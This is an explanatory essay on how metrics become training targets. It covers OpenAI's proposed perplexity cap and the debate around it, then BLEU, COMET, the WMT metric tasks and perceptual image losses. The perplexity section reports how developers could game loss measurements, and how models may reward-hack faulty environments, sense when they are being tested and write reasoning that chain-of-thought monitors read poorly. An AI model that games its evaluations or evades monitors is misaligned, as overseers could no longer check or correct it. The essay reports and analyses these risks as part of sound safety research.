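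Pachocki gives several reasons for a shared measure based on perplexity. Models soon reach top scores on benchmarks for particular tasks, whereas OpenAI has used this scale for years. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning starts, which gives them an early warning. The issue became urgent for him when, soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

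The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants developers to agree on how to test the models and challenge one another's safety arguments. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should lie or when it should take effect.

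Pachocki concedes four weaknesses. Companies measure loss on different data, so their figures are not directly comparable. Loss does not show what a model can do. It does not fall when a model learns to reason step by step, even though this makes the model far more capable. Nobody knows how low loss can go.

Choosing a limit requires knowing how much progress a given drop in loss represents, which depends on the unknown floor. Suppose a developer lowers its loss from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.30, that removes 13% of the loss that any model could still eliminate (0.06 out of 0.46). If the floor is 0.60, it removes 38% (0.06 out of 0.16). The same drop could therefore be a small advance or a much larger one, and developers choosing a limit would not know which.

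The table of abilities is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Pachocki matched the abilities to the values afterwards. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post that collects early reactions, quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 is a real prediction, but it is hard to prove wrong because Pachocki says he does not know what the new capabilities will be.

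### How fast OpenAI's loss has fallen

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed OpenAI's figures two days later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint to the values for 13 models since GPT-3.5. They left OpenAI's internal model out of the fit. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the newer rate continued, log-perplexity would fall from the internal model's 0.732 to Pachocki's 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four.

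A straight line fits the earlier period poorly. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which equals more than three years of progress at 0.022 a year, but OpenAI released the two models only months apart. Loss then hardly changed for almost three years, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores. OpenAI's models still improved greatly over that period, mainly through reinforcement learning and the move to step-by-step reasoning. The exact ratio is also quite uncertain, and 机器之心 reports METR's range as roughly four to ten.

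On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for the bend. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Solving the old problems, applying the accumulated ideas and using the spare computing power would then produce a burst of progress without a lasting change in its speed. gw presents this as the default hypothesis, not as an established fact. The explanation fits the long flat stretch before 2026 well, and a few more models should show whether the steep rate lasts.

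The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that the shape of the curve may come from how loss is measured. OpenAI tests on code and recent models train on more code, so their loss on code might fall faster than their general ability rises. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. It is also unclear whether the published values are adjusted for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

There is some evidence against Ord's explanation. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov calculated the perplexities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on code, web text and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three rankings were very similar, and the choice of text barely affected the results. But these were other companies' models, so the result makes an artefact in OpenAI's curve less likely but doesn't rule it out.

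### Kaplan's reply: equal loss, unequal ability

Jared Kaplan, first author on the 2020 scaling laws paper, is now chief science officer at Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

One is that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. To show how much this leaves out, Kaplan compared loss with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 reports these values from his charts:

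| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

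GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 on this scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. The three Claude Sonnet models also differ by more than 10 points at equal loss.

Loss figures from different companies also cannot be compared directly, because each company measures loss on its own data. In the table, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have losses of 0.761 and 0.237, although their capability scores are only three points apart. The capability scores are not perfectly comparable either, since Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones.

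Within each company, models with much lower loss are still much more capable, and Anthropic's November model has the company's lowest loss and highest score. Small differences in loss are a less reliable guide to capability. An internal Anthropic model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Claude Opus 5.5 had a higher loss, 0.243, but also a higher score, 177.4. A fixed limit depends on such small differences because it separates models just above a line from those just below it.

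Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on loss would leave untouched. The data covered 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov adjusted the perplexities for differences between tokenisers and fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's capability score from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date. The formula explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year:

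6.9 / 13.3 ≈ 0.52

If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, leaving it at 52% (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure that it does. The companies in the sample were free to improve pretraining, and under a cap they would probably put more money and staff into reinforcement learning, so progress could be faster than 52%. It could also be slower if gains from reinforcement learning start to run out without better base models.

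Kaplan nevertheless considers loss a better guide to capability than the total computation used in training, which several laws now use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less, including some that were the most capable available at the time, because better algorithms now achieve more with the same computation. Unlike a limit on computation, a limit on loss would reflect such improvements in pretraining.

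### A limit reverses the incentive to cheat

A developer who wants a good benchmark score has reason to make a model look better than it is, for instance by training on the test questions. Researchers guard against this by keeping test data secret and collecting new text that no model can have memorised. Under a safety limit on pretraining loss, a developer near the limit instead wants the measured loss to be higher than the model's abilities would suggest. Secret test data do not prevent this, because a developer can worsen a model's predictions on all text without knowing which text the examiners will use.

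Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. A model that never produces the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text with a Z in it, and its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would spot this trick at once. A milder version is harder to see. Suppose that a developer makes a model give some tokens, which together account for 1% of the test text, a thousandth of the probability they would otherwise receive. The average loss then rises by

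0.01 × ln(1,000) ≈ 0.069

This would raise a model's loss from 0.69, in the middle of Pachocki's window, to about 0.76, the level of GPT-6.2 Astra. If the developer chose tokens that matter little in practice, or reversed the change later, the model would stay almost as useful. The speech-recognition experiment by Zeineldeen and colleagues shows that this is possible, since perplexity quadrupled with almost no increase in word errors.

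Kaplan's second objection is that developers, even acting in good faith, could make changes that raise the measured loss without weakening the final model after reinforcement learning. Developers gradually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment, towards the end of pretraining, and a different schedule can leave the loss higher. They can add other training objectives alongside next-token prediction, or replace it with another method such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once. They can also neglect to make their training text resemble the format of the test text. These changes do almost no commercial harm, because neither customers nor staff use a model for its pretraining loss.

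Kaplan argues that capability scores are safer in this respect. A company that wanted a low score would have to make its product worse or lie about the result, and auditors can detect lies more easily than convenient technical choices. This argument is more convincing for models on sale than for models used only internally. A company could test an unreleased model with poor instructions or too little time to reason, and no customer could notice.

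Critics disagree about how serious the problem is. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman says perplexity is very easy to game because a developer could surely raise it with little effect on the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replies that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though he accepts that deliberate sabotage on a given dataset would be simple. Larsen and colleagues prefer a concrete number to a promise to write a convincing safety case, but they think using one would require either good faith or competent auditors.

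Such auditors would read the training code and inspect the data. They could also train a suspect model briefly to recover abilities its developer had hidden, then measure the loss again. The extra training should undo a simple change such as suppressing tokens. It would help less if a developer had adopted a new training objective or an unusual tokeniser in good faith. In those cases, Larsen and colleagues expect real disagreement about what counts as gaming.

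Hardly any of the evidence linking loss to ability covers developers who benefit from high loss. The models in those studies came from developers who wanted low loss or had no reason to want it high, so a correlation of −0.95 among them is weak evidence of how loss would track ability under a limit that rewards high values. To validate loss as a limit, researchers would have to ask teams to build the most capable model they can while keeping its measured loss above a threshold, then check how capable the models are and whether auditors catch the teams.

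### Whether a limit on loss would make development safer

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap would change how companies train for the worse. They could take a smaller base model and apply much more reinforcement learning, or quietly move ordinary next-token prediction into that later stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models earn rewards. A scoring mistake in one task can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended goal, and heavy training amplifies the effect. Kaplan links some recently reported alignment incidents to faulty environments, and cites preliminary audit scores as a sign that models with stronger pretraining behave better.

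OpenAI is more worried about the base models. As loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so monitoring that reasoning reveals less of what they are doing. Pachocki expects this problem to grow and models to get better at telling when someone is testing or training them. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is somewhat harder to read, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. Kaplan acknowledges the trend but points out that developers can build monitors on stronger base models too, and he judges it more dangerous to restrict pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted.

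The disagreement is largely empirical. If most dangerous behaviour comes from badly designed rewards, a cap on pretraining alone might increase it, but if the main danger is that capable base models reason in ways people can't observe, the cap addresses it directly. So far each company relies mostly on its own models for evidence, and neither has published an experiment that varies pretraining and reinforcement learning separately while holding capability constant.

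Another drawback would appear once the limit ended. Unless the rules also restrict research, companies will keep finding better training methods while they wait. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang. A company that broke the rules, or waited until they were relaxed, could apply all the stored improvements at once and quickly return to near the old trend. Someone might also leak or steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. For example, a company that has moved its computers to other work can move them back. They consider the delay worthwhile unless the later burst does more harm than the extra time does good.

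They also doubt that existing base models are weak enough for a cap to be sufficient. Companies may already be able to create a superhuman AI researcher through reinforcement learning alone, and that system could probably build more capable successors while staying under the cap. The difficulty of comparing companies worries them much less, because a third party could assemble a shared test set. The unknown floor and the missing link between loss and specific abilities both affect the decision about when to slow down, and they think the time to do so has already come.

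On balance, the AI Futures Project favours a limit on perplexity if a reasonable third party applies it. Pachocki did not name a third party. Larsen and colleagues rate the limit below other proposals for slowing development, and would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused algorithms. Stein-Perlman is more critical and would rather limit the computing power that companies may use, or require delays before they deploy new models.

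Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores after training and tests of whether models can evade monitors. He would also include estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research and how far people remain involved. Independent evaluators inside the companies would test unreleased models, and developers would wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for AI research. Pachocki had also asked for "other measurements", so the two companies mainly differ over whether a loss value alone should ever be enough to stop a project.

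## BLEU: a development aid for translation that became a training target and a publication standard

BLEU is an automatic score for machine translation that measures how many words and short phrases a program's translation shares with human translations of the same text. IBM researchers introduced it in 2002 so that developers could check quickly whether a change had improved their system. A method for tuning systems directly on BLEU followed a year later, and researchers came to publish gains in BLEU as evidence that one method was better than another. Perplexity had moved from training into evaluation, but BLEU moved the other way while also gaining authority as an evaluation standard.

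### The formula

A sentence usually has many good translations, so a program cannot simply check for one correct wording. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) proposed comparing a machine's output, the candidate, with one or more reference translations by professional translators. Its basic measure is n-gram precision, the share of the candidate's n-word sequences that also occur in a reference.

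A bad translation can easily score high on plain precision. In one example from the BLEU paper, the candidate is the word "the" repeated seven times, and the references are "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". Every word of the candidate occurs in a reference, so its precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that a word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference that uses it most. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

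Precision also does nothing to punish omissions. The two-word candidate "of the" can have perfect precision as a translation of a long sentence. BLEU deals with this through a brevity penalty, BP, which depends on the candidate's total length c and the reference length r (where there are several references, the closest in length counts):

BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

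Here p₁ to p₄ are the clipped precisions for sequences of one to four words, and the second factor is their geometric mean. A 90-word translation with a reference length of 100 words has a penalty of e^(1 − 100/90), or about 0.89.

Another example from the same paper is an English version of a Chinese sentence about the army's obedience to the party. The good candidate has 18 words. It matches the three references on 17 of 18 single words, 10 of 17 pairs, 7 of 16 triples and 4 of 15 four-word sequences, and it is as long as one of the references, so

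BLEU = 1 × (17/18 × 10/17 × 7/16 × 4/15)^(1/4) ≈ 0.50

If any of the four precisions is zero, the whole score is zero. This often happens with a single sentence but rarely with a large test set, because BLEU adds up the matches over all sentences before dividing. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100 and report it in BLEU points.

### What IBM checked

Papineni and colleagues tested BLEU on 500 sentences from 40 Chinese news stories. Each sentence had five English translations. Three came from commercial translation programs, one from a person who was a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English, and one from a native English speaker. Measured against two reference translations, the programs scored 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09, and the two people scored 0.19 and 0.26.

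Twenty judges, none of them professional translators, then rated 250 translations on a scale from 1 to 5. These were all five versions of 50 randomly chosen sentences. Ten judges were native English speakers who rated only how readable and fluent the English was. The other ten were native Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for several years. The correlation between BLEU and the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers.

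Each of these correlations uses only five data points, and the two human translators were so much better than the programs that almost any sensible metric would have correlated well. The higher correlation comes from the judges who rated only the English, so it is not evidence that BLEU detects mistranslations. The bilingual judges could not reliably tell the two human translators apart, although BLEU gave them very different scores.

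The comparison among the three programs is more impressive. BLEU scores placed the middle program 75% of the way from the worst to the best, and the English speakers' ratings placed it 74% of the way. To test whether the small gaps between systems' BLEU scores were due to chance, Papineni and colleagues divided the test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences, scored each block separately, and found that the differences between neighbouring systems were statistically significant. The order of the five systems also stayed the same with only one reference per story.

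"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" made fairly modest claims for its metric, whose name stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy". The paper presented BLEU as a substitute for skilled human judges when developers need quick or frequent evaluations. Human evaluation could take months, while developers needed to weed out bad ideas every day. BLEU only had to agree with human judges on average over a test set, not on single sentences. The paper also warned against even rough comparisons between scores based on different numbers of references, since the same human translator scored 0.26 with two references and 0.35 with four. It did not examine how tuning systems to score well would affect BLEU's correlation with human judgments.

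### Tuning translation systems on BLEU

A statistical translation system of the early 2000s produced many candidate translations of a sentence and scored each with a weighted sum of features, such as how probable the candidate was according to a language model and how often its phrases had translated the source phrases before. Developers usually chose the weights that made the known correct translations as probable as possible, but this was only loosely related to the quality of the translation the system finally picked.

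Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, replaced this criterion with the evaluation metric. Optimizing BLEU directly is difficult because it does not change smoothly with the weights. A small adjustment usually leaves the system's choice of translation unchanged, but at some point the choice switches and the score jumps. The method handles this by computing exactly how the error changes as each weight varies, as Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008) explain in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*.

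Suppose a sentence has three candidates whose total scores depend on one weight w as follows:

A: 3

B: 2 + w

C: 2w

The system picks A if w is below 1, B if w is between 1 and 2, and C above that. BLEU can therefore change only at w = 1 and w = 2, so the program needs to calculate it only once in each of the three intervals. Thousands of sentences produce many more switching points, but still a finite number, and the program can pick the interval with the best BLEU over the whole set. It then does the same for the other weights, translates the text again to get new candidates, and repeats the process until the score stops rising.

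Speech researchers had trained their language models on likelihood largely because they could not minimise word errors directly. Translation researchers could now train on the score they reported, at least for a small set of weights. Nine years later, in *Direct Error Rate Minimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, Chung and Galley wrote that minimum error rate training was often the preferred method. They saw its weakness as its reliance on a list of candidates, which contains only some of the translations a system could produce.

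This change of role needed its own validation, because a metric that ranks existing systems well may still be a bad training target. In experiments in 2010, TER, a metric that counts the edits needed to turn a translation into the reference, correlated well with human judgements. But people tended to prefer the output of systems tuned on BLEU, or on its close relative NIST, to that of systems tuned on TER. This supported the common practice of tuning on BLEU, though only in comparison with the other metrics available, and the evidence came seven years after the practice began.

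### Reinforcement learning on BLEU

Neural networks replaced these systems in the mid-2010s. Developers trained neural translators mainly to predict the next word of a human translation, and some then added a stage of reinforcement learning with BLEU or a close variant as the reward.

Google tried this on the system it was about to put into its public translation service. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), reinforcement learning on a BLEU-like score for single sentences could raise BLEU on the test set, but human raters who compared translations side by side saw hardly any improvement.

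However, the gain in BLEU was small and the raters compared only a small sample, so they may have missed a slight improvement. They could detect large improvements, since in the same kind of comparison they found that the new system made roughly 60% fewer errors than Google's old phrase-based system on several major language pairs. The result fits the weak form of Goodhart's law and shows no sign of the harmful, strong form.

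Reinforcement learning might exploit BLEU more than minimum error rate training did because it can adjust every parameter of a large network. The older method adjusted only a handful of weights on features that engineers had chosen as likely to matter for translation, which left few ways to raise the score without translating better.

### What BLEU misses

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, showed that many different translations can receive the same BLEU score, because the score does not depend on where in the sentence a match occurs. A candidate translation can be cut wherever two neighbouring words do not appear as a pair in any reference, and the resulting blocks can be put in any order without losing a match.

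The 18-word candidate about the army has seven such points and therefore eight blocks, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 ways. One of them, "of the party always the obeys ensures that the military commands which it is a guide to action", gets the same 0.50 as the original. No real system would produce this sentence, but the example shows that equal BLEU scores do not imply equal quality. BLEU also gives a missing "not" the same weight as a missing "the", and counts a good synonym as an error unless one of the references contains it.

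Callison-Burch and colleagues also found cases where this affected the ranking of real systems. In a competition organised by NIST, the American standards agency, which had adopted BLEU for its evaluations, human judges ranked first an entry that BLEU ranked much lower. People had helped to edit that entry's output, so its wording differed from that of the automatic systems. In another comparison, BLEU greatly underrated Systran, a commercial program based on hand-written rules, relative to statistical systems. Statistical systems had an advantage on a metric that rewards matching phrases because they learn their phrases from human translations and, in this period, were often tuned on BLEU.

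Other critics examined how researchers calculated the score. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) pointed out that BLEU depends on how a program splits the text into words and whether it distinguishes capital letters. Researchers often made these choices differently without reporting them, and the resulting differences in score could be larger than the gains that papers claimed. Perplexity has the same problem with tokenisation, but for BLEU the remedy was simple. Post released SacreBLEU, a program that applies a standard procedure to the raw text and prints the settings it used.

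*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) re-examined the correlations with human ratings that had justified automatic metrics. It used results from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which runs competitions for translation systems and for the metrics used to grade them. When outliers, mostly very poor systems, were removed, the correlation between BLEU and human ratings often fell sharply.

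A single outlier can greatly inflate the correlation between BLEU and human ratings. In an invented example, four systems have BLEU scores of 30, 31, 32 and 33 and human ratings of 72, 70, 73 and 71, which gives a correlation of 0. Adding a fifth system with a BLEU score of 10 and a human rating of 40 raises the correlation to 0.99, even though BLEU still cannot rank the four good systems. Mathur and colleagues also compared pairs of systems and found that small differences in BLEU often did not correspond to any difference people could detect. They recommended that researchers stop using BLEU and not base important conclusions on small changes in any metric.

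### BLEU as a publication standard

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) reviewed 769 papers. Almost all used BLEU, and most used no other metric, although researchers had proposed many alternatives during the years it covered. Many papers copied scores from earlier work without checking that they had been calculated in a comparable way, and tests of statistical significance had become less common. BLEU had become the main evidence for claims that one method was better than another, a use that its 2002 validation did little to support.

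Kocmi and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, tested how well metrics help a company choose between two translation systems. They assembled a very large set of human judgements, mostly from development work at Microsoft, and counted how often each metric ranked the two systems in the same order as the human raters. Several newer metrics did better than BLEU. Kocmi and colleagues argued that relying on BLEU alone had held back better models and led to bad decisions about which systems to release.

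In 2018 NAACL, the North American association for computational linguistics, gave Papineni and colleagues a test-of-time award for BLEU. The same year, Reiter's *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* collected the correlations between BLEU and human evaluation that earlier papers had reported. Reiter concluded that the evidence supported using BLEU for its original purpose, as a diagnostic aid for people developing translation systems, but not for judging individual texts, evaluating other kinds of text generation or testing scientific hypotheses.

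### The case for comparing versions of one system

Callison-Burch and colleagues had taken a similar position in 2006. They thought BLEU was suitable for tracking gradual changes to a single system, comparing systems that work in similar ways and, until a better metric was available, tuning weights.

The argument is that two versions of one system share most of their phrasing. Papineni and colleagues gave the example of a system that produces "East Asian economy" where every reference has "economy of East Asia". BLEU penalises this good phrase equally in both versions, so the difference between their scores is unaffected. Systran's phrasing differed from that of its competitors, so BLEU would not necessarily penalise them equally.

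When the systems being compared share the same habits, a metric's bias towards those habits cancels out, but noise remains. The metric's correlation with human ratings also shrinks among similar systems, even if it is equally precise everywhere. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used 14 language pairs to estimate how large a difference in BLEU has to be to be reliable. A difference of 0.87 points gives 80% confidence that it is statistically significant, which means that another sample of sentences would probably put the systems in the same order on BLEU. For 80% confidence that human raters would also find a significant difference, the gap has to be about 3.0 points, although many researchers had considered 0.5 sufficient.

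The figure of 3.0 comes from a mix of very different systems, so a smaller difference might be enough when comparing two versions of one system. But a developer who accepts every half-point gain is mostly relying on luck.

The defence also assumes that nobody made the change in order to raise BLEU. Google's experiment compared two versions of the same network, which should have been ideal for BLEU. But one version had been trained on a BLEU-like reward, so the two no longer shared the same traits that BLEU scores wrongly.

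### Metrics trained on human ratings

Newer metrics are trained on human judgments and are meant to correct BLEU's failure to measure meaning. COMET, the best known, starts from a language model that already represents the meaning of text in many languages. Its developers trained it to predict the ratings people had given translations in earlier WMT competitions. Lavie and colleagues describe COMET-22, a version that converts the source text, the candidate and the reference into lists of numbers and calculates a quality score from them. It can recognise a synonym that appears in no reference. In the comparison by Kocmi and colleagues, COMET's scores matched human choices most often.

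A sister metric, COMETKiwi, needs no reference at all. This made a new use possible, because a program can apply it to a text that nobody has translated yet. A developer can have a system write 100 translations of a sentence and keep the one with the highest score, a method called re-ranking. Minimum Bayes risk decoding does something similar with metrics that do need a reference. It treats the other candidates as references and picks the translation with the best average:

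chosen translation = the candidate h with the largest value of (1/N) × [metric(h, r₁) + … + metric(h, r_N)]

where r₁ to r_N are the candidates that serve as references. Developers also use learned metrics to filter training data and as rewards in reinforcement learning. The human ratings served as a training signal for the metric, the metric became an evaluation standard, and it now helps to shape the translations that it evaluates.

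Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call the result metric interference. Their group includes Ricardo Rei, who led the development of COMET. They studied two common uses of a metric, filtering training data and choosing outputs, and found that both strongly distorted its scores for individual translations, which lost correlation with human judgement. The same happened to metrics that had not been optimised directly, although many developers had thought they could avoid the problem by selecting with one metric and evaluating with another.

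The arithmetic of selection explains why a second metric may not help. Take again a score made up of true quality and independent error, each with a variance of 1. Suppose that half of the error's variance comes from habits shared with a second metric, perhaps because both learned from the same ratings, and that the second metric's remaining error is independent. A translation that the developer selects for its score of 2 on the first metric then has

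expected quality = 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1

expected score on the second metric = 2 × (1 + 0.5) / (1 + 1) = 1.5

The second metric overstates the quality by half, although it played no part in the selection. A metric with unrelated errors would give the correct average of 1. Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust for when developers cannot avoid interference.

### The WMT metrics tasks in 2025 and 2026

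WMT's organisers have to deal with this bias every year, because many competitors use metrics to build their systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour entries that use re-ranking or minimum Bayes risk decoding, and that a ranking based on human evaluation will replace the preliminary one. Automatic metrics still had some influence on the final result, because the organisers used them to choose which systems' translations people would rate.

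Lavie and colleagues measured how systems tuned on metrics affect those metrics' agreement with human ratings. They compared each metric with human ratings, first across all the systems and then across only those that had probably not been tuned on any metric, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. They scored agreement by whether the metric and the human ratings supported the same conclusion, with similar certainty, about which system in each pair was better. A dummy metric that uses only the source text, and so cannot distinguish between translations, scores about 0.51.

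| Metric | Agreement, all systems | Agreement, untuned systems only |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 (also trained on human ratings) | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| chrF (matches letters instead of words) | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted to grade translations | 0.849 | 0.840 |

COMET-22 was clearly worse than BLEU on the full set of systems but equal to it once the tuned systems were removed. BLEU's performance hardly changed, presumably because few developers optimise for it any more. The metric that improved most, by 0.112, was deliberately given only the translation, without the source or reference. This suggests that tuned systems had picked up stylistic features that learned metrics score highly regardless of accuracy. The two groups of systems may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tuning. The organisers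 still advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric used in its training.

Large language models were best at ranking whole systems in 2025. Surprisingly, the three best groups of metrics on single passages were led by YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, which compare a translation with a reference and are not trained on human ratings. The organisers could not fully explain this. They had chosen unusually difficult texts, longer passages and more languages than in earlier years, so the trained metrics may have been applied to material unlike their training data. COMETKiwi, one of the trained metrics, scored 0.526 for ranking systems, barely better than the source-only dummy, which ignores the translation.

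BLEU was built on the assumption that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional's, which had also stopped being true for some languages. For English to Russian, human raters ranked the reference translation only ninth to eleventh among 19 entries. BLEU lowers a system's score for departing from the reference, even when the system's translation is better. On language pairs with weak references, BLEU's agreement with human ratings was 0.151 lower than on pairs with strong ones.

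Most metrics were poor at detecting very bad translations. Some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic, and the automatic filter passed them on to human evaluation. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified translations that a human rater had scored below 10 out of 100, using a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. For Serbian, a second human rater reached 86%, the language model Claude 4 73%, COMET-22 42% and BLEU 18%.

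In 2026 the organisers changed the human ratings so that annotators now judge several translations of a passage together. Entrants had to prepare without any earlier data rated this way. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe a grader they built by prompting GPT-5.4 to give a score without listing errors. One task was to separate faultless translations from faulty ones, which requires a cut-off. Because they could not know where the best cut-off would lie under the new ratings, they looked for a grader whose accuracy changed little when the cut-off moved, rather than the one with the highest accuracy on the old ratings.

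The organisers' main conclusion for 2026 is the title of their findings paper, "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", listed in the conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26*. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues similarly found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of systems better than traditional neural metrics did. Human ratings are an imperfect standard, though. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that on some tasks language models agree with human annotators as well as the annotators agree with one another, but that the level of agreement is low.

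Developers have already begun to use these graders as they used COMET. *North Small Translate* (2026) compared metrics on 24,000 human-rated translated passages in ten languages. Language-model graders did best, so the company Cohere relied on them throughout its work on a new translation model. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a series of translations of each passage. Language-model graders then compared the translations in pairs, and the one with the most wins became the entry. A ranking by similar graders would probably overrate such a system, as COMET rankings overrated systems that used COMET to choose their outputs.

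## Image networks as loss functions and as measures of image quality

An object-recognition network computes many thousands of internal activations from a picture before it outputs a label. Image researchers have used these activations to train networks that generate pictures and to compute scores that rank those networks. One such score, LPIPS, grew out of a training loss and was tested against human judgements before it was proposed as a metric. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) was introduced as a metric with much weaker support and became a practical training loss nine years later.

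### Perceptual loss

A network that enlarges small photographs has to fill in missing detail. The simplest loss for training it compares its output with the full-size original pixel by pixel. But *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution* (Johnson, Alahi and Li, 2016) points out that two identical pictures get a large pixel loss if one is shifted by a single pixel. Blurring, by contrast, changes the pixel values little, even though people notice it at once.

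A perceptual loss compares activations instead. Both pictures go through a second network, in this case VGG-16, which had learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The loss is the squared distance between the two sets of activations at a chosen layer:

perceptual loss = ‖φ(output) − φ(target)‖² / (C × H × W)

Here φ stands for the activations, C is the number of features in the layer, and H and W are the height and width of the activation grid. VGG-16 stays fixed, and training adjusts only the network that produces the pictures. The idea is that a network that can tell objects apart has already learned to detect the differences that matter to people.

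Johnson and colleagues trained two otherwise identical networks, one on pixel loss and the other on perceptual loss. The perceptual-loss network produced sharper edges and finer details, such as individual eyelashes, but also left a faint cross-hatch pattern visible under magnification. This network scored worse on the two standard metrics, PSNR and SSIM, partly because PSNR is the pixel loss on another scale and so favors the network trained on that loss. They therefore printed example pictures so that readers could compare the results.

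### How LPIPS earned its new role

By 2018 perceptual losses were common, and Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, asked how well they matched human perception. They collected about 484,000 judgements. For each one, a person saw a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph with two altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. Each forced choice took about three seconds and required no rating scale.

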